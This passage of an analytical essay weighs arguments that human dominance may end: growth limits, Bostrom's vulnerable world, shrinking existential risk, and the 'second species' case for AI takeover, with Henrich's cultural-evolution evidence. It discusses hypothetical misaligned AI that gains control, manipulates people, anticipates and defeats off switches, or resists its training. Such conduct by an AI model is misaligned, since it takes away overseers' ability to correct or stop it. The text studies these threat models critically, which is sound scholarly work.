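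The last premise is much weaker, because growth could stop while humans stayed in charge. Dominance has never depended on fast growth. Through most of the farming era output doubled about once in 900 years, and people still took land from other species. Karnofsky considers stagnation possible but doesn't expect it, because the long historical trend is towards acceleration. The researcher David Roodman fitted a curve to past output that reaches infinity this century, and Karnofsky takes it as a sign that growth may become as fast as physical limits allow. But doubling times have been getting longer for half a century. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent slowdown is the better guide. A modeller commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* said the data are so bad that "fancy math" may be no more useful than verbal debate.

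Karnofsky's other two outcomes are collapse and an explosion of growth. Collapse would end human control over planetary affairs, though survivors might keep some dominance. Explosive growth would be brief, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the limits in about 250 years, or 20 if it doubled every month. Karnofsky thinks advanced AI could drive such growth and produce more than people could follow, which would threaten human control. That conclusion depends on what AI systems will be able to do and who will direct them, which calculations about atoms cannot determine.

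### An invention that is ruinous by default

The second argument doesn't depend on how fast the economy grows. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom reasons that if the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it, and they can't put it back because nobody can uninvent a technology.

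"By default" refers to Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary widely, so many act from self-interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some point unless it has moved far enough out of this condition.

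Bostrom sets a low threshold for devastation: any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, and the nearly seven billion survivors would still dominate other species. The hypothesis could therefore be true without human dominance ending. An argument that dominance might end needs something closer to Bostrom's stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the result is extinction or permanent ruin.

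He distinguishes four types of vulnerability by how the harm comes about.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people suffice | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A state that strikes first can destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons |
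| 2b | Very many people gain from acts that are each slightly harmful | Ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its users proceed in good faith | A physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

The Type 1 risk depends on the size of the world's population. If one person in a million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, there are 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed to kill 15% of the world's population could be anywhere from one or two to more than a thousand. Half of a large group would often still be enough, and Bostrom suggests that halving the number of willing attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk from such weapons by only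 5 or 10%.

### Nuclear weapons as a test

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the method secret, because other physicists would have discovered it, and warning them would have spread it. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but people with a grievance or a plan for extortion would probably still have destroyed cities.

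Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Bostrom credits this partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation. This record is good evidence that institutions can manage a very dangerous technology, at least when it needs rare materials and large factories.

The Cold War is also evidence of their limits. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet the world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Scholars still disagree about how much luck it took to avoid a nuclear war. It also helped that, from the mid-1960s, each side could expect to strike back after an attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. If they had been easy to track, each side would have had more reason to attack first.

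Scientists also made serious mistakes about the weapons. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the bomb's designers, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. But scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. A similar error in the 1942 calculation could have ended human history.

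Nuclear weapons therefore show that a technology's danger can depend on physical facts that nobody chose. We can't infer from them how many black balls there are, if any. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. He argues that engineers build new technologies step by step from existing ones, so researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, find the dangerous branches, and avoid them. Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests imagining that the balls' texture gives a clue to their colour, and he favours delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

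A map would be most useful for technologies close to existing ones, and the atomic bomb was not close to anything a naval expert knew in 1930. Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist who has worked on AI, points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that without modern physics nobody would expect two inert lumps of metal to destroy a city when brought together. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, insisted that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for a small group to cause a catastrophe, but he admits that this view rests largely on intuition formed by long training in physics.

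Bostrom's main remedies are much better preventive policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while software looks for signs of an attack. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. The tradeoff is awkward for human control because humanity as a whole would be better able to prevent disasters, but most people might lose any say in what it did.

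### Whether the risk falls

Even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it never falls. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that ends human dominance for good. The chance of avoiding it for *t* years is 0.999<sup>*t*</sup>, which is 37% after 1,000 years and about 0.005% after 10,000. If the risk declines over time, the chance of avoiding catastrophe can be much higher.

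| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls to a half in the second century, a third in the third, and so on | 75% | 60% | 0 |
| Halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the risks of all future centuries add up to only twice the risk of the first. In the middle row, the risk also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit. Human dominance can therefore last indefinitely only if the risk falls fast enough.

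Many writers who think the present danger is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that some planetary civilisations learn to limit what they do with science and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He defines such a catastrophe as extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Participants at a conference in Oxford in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. These figures are judgements by people who study the subject, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

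The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts from a simple model of Ord's in which every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected number of further centuries is then (1 − *r*)/*r*. A risk of 20% per century gives four more centuries, and a risk of 0.1% gives nearly a thousand. Someone who thinks the risk is high now and will not fall must therefore expect a short future.

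A time of perils changes this result only if the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century for three centuries, which humanity has a 51% chance of surviving. The expected future is about 510 centuries if the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, but only about 27 centuries if it falls to 2%. Thorstad concludes that the case for treating the prevention of extinction as astronomically important usually depends on the risk falling to a very low level, and he considers the evidence for such a fall weak.

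Some economists' models produce such a fall. According to a comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post about Thorstad's argument, one model by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes that safety research reduces risk quickly and exponentially. This is close to assuming the last row of the table. Another possible cause of a fall is settlement beyond the Earth, which Rendall (2024) discusses in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad. If a disaster destroyed only one settlement, the others could survive. But they would do little to keep humans dominant on the Earth, and they might not be safe from a hostile machine or a war that could travel between them.

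Nobody has shown whether the risk will fall quickly. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen greatly since 1986, but each new kind of weapon or machine may add a new risk. Natural dangers, such as asteroids, are too rare to change the overall risk much.

### The odds against an exceptional century

If the present is a time of perils, people alive now occupy a remarkable position, because what they do could decide whether there is a long future at all. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) argues that such claims need very strong evidence. He asks whether the present is the most influential time ever, measuring influence by how much good a person can do by spending resources directly instead of investing them. The Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, notes in its summary of the paper that one dollar growing at 5%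 a year becomes $17,000 in 200 years, so an altruist should spend it now only if present opportunities are exceptionally good.

He argues first that we should reason as if each of us were a random person among everyone who will ever live. If humanity has a long future, almost all of those people will live after us, and the chance that any given person lives at the most influential time is tiny. Second, he argues that people's ability to influence events has been growing, so we should expect later generations to have even more influence.

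The first argument depends on how one accounts for the possibility of a short future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that only 200 billion people will ever live and a 90% chance that 10<sup>15</sup> will, and that ten billion of them are born this century. This century then contains 5% of all people if the future is short and 0.001% if it is long. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a starting probability of about 0.5% that this is the most influential century. Using only the average number of people would give about 0.001%. A starting probability of 0.5% is still low, but ordinary evidence can overcome it.

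*Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential*, a reply to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, adds that if the future is long, the main surprise is that we live so early. Once we accept that, it isn't very surprising that some early period matters a great deal. Karnofsky's calculation provides some evidence that our period is unusual. If growth at today's rate can continue for at most 82 more centuries, this is already one of the fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, unless economies repeatedly shrink and recover.

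MacAskill's prior counts against confident forecasts that everything will be decided soon. It does little to undermine the weaker claim that human dominance will end at some time, since that claim doesn't require the present century to be special. Also, by his definition, a very dangerous century would not count as influential if people had almost no means of reducing the danger.

### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

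The economist Tyler Cowen rejects most forecasts of this kind, both optimistic and pessimistic. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nearly everyone now alive in the United States has lived "outside of history", protected by American power and the absence of radical technological change, but that upheaval is normal over longer periods. Nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw the scientific revolution or the wars of religion, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era knew what it would bring. Cowen thinks the effects of AI will be similarly hard to predict. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario, including human extinction, unlikely.

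He also suggests that people who think about AI for a long time become pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society would adapt and hold together. He argues that stopping is not a real option because the calm period is ending anyway, so he favours going ahead while supporting practical work on alignment.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had inferred "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what the aliens would do, but that would be no reason to relax. Listing a hundred possible outcomes wouldn't reduce the chance of death to 1%, because the outcomes are not equally likely and the harmless ones can always be split into more entries.

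Cowen might answer that history gives a low base rate, since people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed everyone. Alexander replies that one could instead count the times a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one. He claims that the successor wiped out its predecessor in every case, which would make the base rate about 100%. Alexander is much too confident about this, since researchers still dispute what happened even to the Neanderthals. But he is still right that the base rate depends on which past cases one treats as similar, and Cowen gives no argument for his choice.

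Alexander goes too far in saying that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. Stagnation, explosion and collapse can't each have a probability of 50%, because at most one of them can happen first. His own estimate of a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction comes from judging the particular case, as he says any estimate must. The history of failed predictions that Cowen describes is a good reason to distrust the precision of such a number, and an equally good reason to distrust a forecast that humans will still be in charge.

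## The argument that a more intelligent species would displace humans

Alexander treats advanced AI as a rival species by using a base rate in which one human species after another gives way to a more intelligent successor. Many writers on AI also treat it as a rival species. The second species argument is that humans dominate the Earth through their intelligence, so more intelligent machines could displace them. Some people who use this argument admit that it leaves a lot out.

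### From Turing to Carlsmith

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of this argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme. Most of the talk describes how a schoolmaster might educate a machine that learns from experience. At the end, Turing assumes for the sake of argument that such machines are possible. He says they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so at some stage people should expect them "to take control". He doesn't say what goals the machines would have or how their greater intelligence would give them control.

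Turing returned to the subject in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) quotes Turing's remark that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Humans could therefore stop being the most intelligent beings on Earth and still be in control.

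Bostrom made the comparison with animals explicit. His essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes humanity's position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he compared the physicist Edward Witten with Kanzi, an ape who had learned about 200 symbols. Humans and apes like Kanzi last shared an ancestor about 250,000 generations ago, which Bostrom considers too recent for complicated new mechanisms to have evolved since. He concludes that fairly small changes in the brain must explain why humans can build missiles while apes break off branches. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man of the same weight, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on people than on the chimpanzees themselves. Bostrom thinks humanity's fate may come to depend in the same way on a superintelligence, a machine that vastly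 outperforms the best human minds in every important field.

Russell calls this the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. His shortest version of the argument, in *If We Succeed* (2022), is that intelligence gives humans power over other species and people will build systems of superhuman intelligence, so humans will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than themselves.

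The argument's current name comes from *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In *Gentleness and the artificial other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs (artificial general intelligences) would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an intuition pump, an example that prompts a judgement without proving it. One gap he mentions is that people get to build this species.

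### The premises

AI Impacts sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. Therefore, if a cognitively superior "species" appears, humans will no longer control what happens in the future, and most of the future's value will disappear.
3. AI will become that species.

If all three are true, humans will lose control to AI. The weakest point is the "therefore" in step 2, which turns step 1's explanation of one case into a rule for every species. A single case can show that something is possible, but it is very little evidence of how often it would happen. Step 2 also adds a claim about value, which could be false even if humans did lose control.

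Nothing in these steps concerns what AI systems would try to do. Ngo's version does, in four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned with what humans want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance all four premises will prove true if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. Ngo is most confident in the first premise, followed by the fourth, third and second, judging each on the assumption that the lower-numbered ones are true. Even modest doubts about each premise add up. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 41%. At 90% each, it would be 66%.

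He includes goals because he thinks humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence. An equally intelligent species that wanted only its next meal might never have cleared forests.

The remaining premises also depend on what "intelligent" means. In a well-known definition, the AI researcher Shane Legg measures intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Ngo changed this to how well an agent does on a broad range of cognitive tasks. When a commenter on his report pointed out the change, Ngo replied that he had added "cognitive" partly so that a physically stronger agent wouldn't count as more intelligent.

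Russell's definition is closer to Legg's. He calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. On these definitions, a very intelligent machine would already have most of what power requires, so the step from intelligence to power needs little argument. But no written examination could then show that a machine was intelligent enough to be dangerous, because the machine would have to achieve its objectives in the world against opposition. On Ngo's definition, a machine could pass every examination and still have no power, so his fourth premise needs separate support.

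### Whether intelligence made humans dominant

The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes Russell's reply that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, Russell argues, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still dominate them.

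Russell agrees with Kelly that a single scale of intelligence doesn't suit machines. A search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. AI Impacts makes the same point with a calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but doesn't dominate people. Anyone making the argument therefore has to specify which abilities matter. Ngo does so in general terms, predicting that AIs will surpass people at the types of tasks people use to maintain control. These plausibly include planning, making weapons, persuading people and organising large groups.

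Another counterexample from AI Impacts, which is harder to answer, is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. This is partly because they rarely want the same things. But when elephants do prevail over other animals, for example by driving them from a waterhole, it is because of their size. In species other than ours, intelligence seems to bring little power over others. If it brought humans a great deal, something must have been unusual about human intelligence or how people used it.

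Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared human and ape cognition in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying an experimenter's solution to a problem. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. The difference was greatest in learning by copying, which most of the children managed and very few of the apes did.

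At that age, children are no better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects but are far better at learning from others. The primatologist Frans de Waal and three colleagues objected in *Comparing social skills of children and apes* (2008) that the children were dealing with a member of their own species and the apes were not. This could explain part of the social gap, but it also makes the chimpanzees' physical scores more impressive, because the same handicap should have lowered those too. The children's age is a more serious limitation. Human adults understand numbers and machines far better than any ape, and a test of toddlers can't show how much of this advantage comes from a maturing brain and how much from years of teaching.

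The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans came to dominate mainly because they copy one another well enough for useful knowledge to build up over generations, until everyone inherits techniques that nobody could have invented alone. Part of his evidence comes from explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia and ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing it protected them from an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but Burke and Wills didn't know the method, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the people around them, but they hadn't inherited the same knowledge.

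Henrich's most disputed example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The archaeological record suggests that the islanders later stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating fish, and their toolkit at the time of European contact was much smaller than those on the mainland. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich explains this with a model in which everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person alive. The typical learner falls short by an amount *α*, which is larger for harder skills. Learners also vary by an amount *β*, so a few surpass the person they copied. With *N* learners, the average skill changes in each generation by about

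−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

The second term grows with the population because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. The skill improves above a certain population and decays below it. If *α* is nine times *β*, this threshold is about 4,550 people. A slightly harder skill, with *α* ten times *β*, has a threshold of about 12,400. Henrich suggests that the Tasmanians, whom he estimates at about 4,000, were too few and too isolated to keep their most difficult skills.

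Critics dispute both Henrich's facts and his model. Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that the size of a foraging people's toolkit depends on their climate and food supply, and that the Tasmanians had the technology they needed. Giving up fish may have been sensible if seals and other animals provided more fat for the same effort. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) also reject Henrich's explanation, partly because they doubt that everyone in a society copies its most skilled member. There is some evidence for his explanation elsewhere. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones.

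The effect of population size is therefore unsettled, but Henrich's larger claim doesn't depend on Tasmania. In a 2025 article published by the Australian Computer Society, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives the modern example of a nuclear power station, which no single person knows how to build but people collectively do.

British colonists arrived in Tasmania in 1803, and within about thirty years violence, disease and forced removal had emptied most of the island of its Aboriginal people, although their descendants still live there. There is no good reason to think that the colonists were individually more intelligent, but they had guns, ships, a state and a far larger population to draw on. One group can therefore displace another whose members are just as intelligent if it has accumulated more technology and has greater numbers.

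Bostrom could accept most of this. He calls technology the proximate cause of humanity's position and the human mind its ultimate cause, since every invention came from somebody's brain. Kanzi is good evidence for this view, because an ape raised among people learned some of their symbols but none of their engineering. But human history also shows that a human brain achieves little on its own. *Homo sapiens* lived by foraging for most of its existence, and people with much the same brains then developed farming and industry. Step 1 of AI Impacts' argument is true only if "cognitive abilities" includes people's ability to pool and store what they know.

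### Machines that copy what they know

Culture, which critics cite against the second species argument, may strengthen the argument because machines could share knowledge much more easily than people can. A child needs about twenty years to learn a small part of what earlier generations discovered. Bostrom points out that each new copy of a machine mind could start with everything its predecessors knew. Russell similarly expects every embodiment of a general-purpose AI, from a construction robot to office software, to have access to all human knowledge and skills.

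Machines may also think and communicate faster than humans. According to figures in Bostrom's talk, a nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second and sends signals at up to 100 metres per second. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and signals between computers can travel at close to the speed of light. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull, as a brain does.

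Henrich wrote his equation about people, but it helps to show what copying would change. Exact copying makes *α* zero, so skills never decay, and even ten machines could preserve everything they had ever learned. But it also makes *β* zero, so skills never improve. Ten thousand identical machines that make identical attempts learn no more than one does. To improve, they need some source of variation and some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Turing had already proposed varying the machines' choices by giving each one a tape of random digits. Testing is harder to speed up. A machine can check a proof or a chess move almost instantly, but to find out whether a drug works it may have to wait to see whether patients recover.

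This reply rescues the first step of the argument, because if human dominance came from pooled knowledge, machines that pool knowledge better could in principle overtake humans in the same way. But the argument is then no longer about a single highly intelligent machine. A person alone and without tools in a forest full of chimpanzees has no power over them and may be in danger. The human species prevails over chimpanzees because it has billions of members, supply chains and weapons. A comparable machine "species" would need many copies, equipment that works in the physical world, and enough cooperation among the copies. A high score on cognitive tasks does not guarantee any of these. Ngo allows for this in his fourth premise, which relies on the AIs' technology and coordination as well as their intelligence. He adds that the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems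 are, what constraints people place on them, and how well people cooperate.

The comparison with chimpanzees also fails because people can use the knowledge that machines produce. Chimpanzees gained nothing when humans invented writing, because they couldn't read. People can read what machines write and use some machines to check others, so the relevant gap is between machines acting on their own and people with machines to help them. That gap may still become very large if people can no longer follow the machines' work, but it starts smaller than the one between humans and apes.

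Copying can also help people keep control. Turing's schoolmaster had a mechanic who could return a faulty machine to an earlier state so that the lessons could start again. Developers can likewise save a system, test thousands of copies in different situations and restore an old version, whereas chimpanzees had no way to return humans to an earlier state.

Walsh takes some comfort from collective intelligence. He argues that companies such as Apple and Samsung already know and do far more than any individual, and that competition and government regulation keep them in check. But a company consists mostly of people, who can refuse orders, leave or report a crime. If machines did all the work, competition might still stop any one group of machines from dominating the others, but that would not necessarily keep humans in control.

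### When the weaker party gets its way

Humans might still direct a population of more capable machines, but Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, told CNN in 2023 that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Walsh offers two counterexamples, that babies control their parents without being smarter than them and that American presidents are not smarter than all the citizens they lead. He grants that Hinton has a point in general, since intelligence put humans in charge and apes now depend on human goodwill.

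A crying baby can get its parents out of bed at night because they want it to thrive, a motive that natural selection has favoured for as long as mammals have raised their young. But the baby's influence is limited to narrow matters such as getting food and attention. Its parents decide where the family lives and whether the baby is vaccinated, even if it objects. The baby therefore has no control, if control means the ability to steer large outcomes and reverse them.

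People could have a similar influence over machines only if the machines cared about human welfare. Evolution made parents care about their babies, but developers would have to instill this concern in machines through design and training. In August 2025, Hinton suggested that developers try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. The example of the baby shows that alignment would make the weaker party much safer, but not that machines will be aligned.

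A president's power depends on different conditions. Generals and tax officials obey partly because they expect everyone else to obey, and anyone who refuses can lose a job or go to prison. Voters direct experts in a similar way, by choosing the governments that employ them, and they can dismiss a health minister without understanding epidemiology. This arrangement works because voters and experts need each other and neither side could easily win by force. Experts also disagree among themselves, depend on other people for food and protection, and live under the same laws as everyone else. Whether such legal and political ties could bind machines depends on whether machines would still need what people provide.

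These cases also involve small differences in ability. The cleverest citizen and the president can understand each other's plans, and the president can hire advisers as able as any critic. Hinton worries that machines much more intelligent than people would be very good at manipulation. If so, people might keep the formal power to give orders while machines influenced which orders they gave.

The rabies virus is a counterexample that doesn't depend on affection or institutions, and it shows that changing an intelligent animal's behaviour doesn't require intelligence. The virus has five genes and no brain, yet it makes infected dogs more aggressive and fills their saliva with virus, so their bites spread it. It can do this because natural selection has acted on enormous numbers of variants in mammals, whose nervous systems change slowly, and because the infected animal doesn't know what is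 happening to it.

However, the rabies virus produces only a few kinds of behaviour in individual hosts and doesn't control large outcomes. Once people understood the disease, they also found ways to fight it, and the virus could not plan a response. Louis Pasteur and his colleagues used a vaccine on a patient in 1885, and several European countries have since eliminated rabies from foxes by scattering bait containing vaccine.

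People who train an AI system can similarly change its dispositions directly, without having to outwit it, as long as the system can't or doesn't resist. A system that understood its own training might be able to find a countermeasure, as people did against rabies, but it wouldn't necessarily look for one.

### Partners, neighbours and bystanders

A broader objection is that most species don't try to control or destroy each other. Some cooperate, some avoid one another, and most don't interact. People have the means to wipe out many kinds of jellyfish but generally swim elsewhere. Greater ability doesn't necessarily make conflict more attractive, since it also makes cooperation and avoidance easier.

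Ethiopian wolves and geladas, a species of grazing monkey, are an example of cooperation. The wolves could eat young geladas but usually leave them alone and hunt rodents among the herd. *Solitary Ethiopian wolves increase predation success on rodents when among grazing gelada monkey herds* (Venkataraman et al., 2015) found that wolves caught their prey in 67% of attempts among geladas, compared with 25% elsewhere. The arrangement lasts because a wolf gains more from a peaceful herd than from eating an occasional young monkey.

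Partnerships of this kind end when the stronger side finds a better substitute. For thousands of years, people gave horses food and shelter in return for their work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. By 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over most of their work, it had about 3 million. The number fell because people stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, not because they had turned against horses.

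Machines now depend on people to build chip factories, repair power lines and supply much of the knowledge they learn from, so a misaligned machine would have a practical reason to cooperate. That reason would weaken as machines learned to do more of this work themselves.

One species can avoid another only if it has room to do so. Jellyfish are safe from most swimmers because swimmers can easily go elsewhere and have no use for the same patch of water. Machines could in principle get their energy and minerals from uninhabited places, but in the near term they would probably use the same electricity grids, land and water as people, because the infrastructure is already there.

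Indifference can be dangerous even without hostility. People rarely think about plankton, but human activity is warming and acidifying the oceans in which plankton live. Russell imagines a scenario where people are in the plankton's position. A machine told to stop ocean acidification sets off a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and suffocates everyone. According to figures from Mills and colleagues, people could live with the remaining 75%, though open fires would no longer burn. Russell's general point still holds, because a powerful system could ruin something people need without having any objective that concerns them.

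Counting all pairs of species is also misleading. Most pairs never meet or don't use the same resources, so their peaceful relations are little evidence of how rivals behave. Human relations with large land animals are a closer comparison, because these animals need land that people want. Humans helped to wipe out many of these species in prehistory, and wild land mammals have declined steeply since 1850.

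Yet not all of those animals have done badly. There are now more than 1,000 mountain gorillas, many more than in the 1980s, because rangers guard them, vets treat their injuries and tourists pay to see them. The gorillas did not cause this recovery and cannot make it last. Russell's gorilla problem still applies to them, because their future is secure only while enough people want them to survive.

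Carlsmith wants people to approach AI systems as possible fellow creatures as well as tools and competitors, but he uses the death of Timothy Treadwell, the subject of the film *Grizzly Man*, to warn that affection may not be returned. Treadwell spent thirteen summers among Alaskan bears and refused to carry bear spray, and in 2003 a bear killed him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith also discusses *My Octopus Teacher*, in which Craig Foster dives every day to visit an octopus that comes to trust him. He notes that Foster had little to fear, since he was the more powerful of the two. People would not have that advantage over much more capable machines.

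### The analogy without premises about goals

Suppose nobody knows whether advanced AI systems would pursue large-scale goals, or whether those goals would conflict with human ones. This removes Ngo's second and third premises and leaves only a conditional claim about ability. If a population of machines became better than people at the tasks that keep people in control, and could act without human help, then what happened to people would depend mainly on what the machines did.

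The chimpanzee case supports this conditional, but it is not evidence that the outcome would be bad. Chimpanzees in a forest that a mining company wants and chimpanzees in a well-funded reserve are equally unable to overrule humans. Their fates differ because the people who deal with them have different aims. Under this conditional, humans would lose control even if the machines treated them very well, because humans could no longer reverse decisions they disliked.

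The analogy also answers two common reasons for confidence that humans will stay in control. One is that machines have no bodies to match ours. But chimpanzees are stronger than people and still lost the contest for land, so physical strength doesn't protect a species from a better-organised rival. The other is that people could always switch the machines off. Bostrom replies that humans have an off switch too, since they can be choked, but chimpanzees and Neanderthals didn't stop humanity because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He argues that a superintelligence could do the same. This is a good reply to the view that having a switch is enough, but it doesn't show that switches are useless. People design the machines, own the buildings and control the power supply from the start, and chimpanzees never had that kind of control over early humans.

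The analogy with gorillas is a poor basis for estimating how likely AI is to displace humans, mainly because AI developers choose what to train their systems for, though they may do it badly. The ancestors of gorillas did not choose the traits of the first humans, test them before releasing them, or train them to be helpful to gorillas. But people may have far less time to notice a mistake than the ancestors of gorillas, who had millions of years in which little went wrong. Machines that learn from human writing will also know far more about people than early humans knew about gorillas, which could make them better at both cooperating with us and deceiving us.

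Russell himself considers the analogy he named insufficient. He writes that if people had only a vague unease about superior intelligence, the only plausible response would be to try to curtail AI research, a prospect he strongly dislikes. He therefore looks for the specific way in which better AI could go wrong, and concludes that the problem lies in the objectives people give to machines.

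## The argument from natural selection among AI systems

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. He described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than animals or plants ever had. People were in effect breeding machines, since they built each generation and kept the designs that worked best. Butler expected the relationship to reverse, with people becoming to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", a line that Boudry and Friederich quote. He thought people might be quite comfortable as domestic animals, yet he ended the article by calling for the destruction of every machine.

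Russell sees the danger in the objectives that people give machines. Butler's comparison with breeding suggests that machines could also acquire dispositions nobody gave them, because machines with those dispositions left more copies. Boudry and Friederich point out that many early writers on the subject, and some recent ones, wrongly assumed that evolution always moves towards greater intelligence, which made machines look like the next stage. A sound version of the argument has to show that selection would act on AI systems and which traits it would spread.

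### Lewontin's conditions and selfish traits

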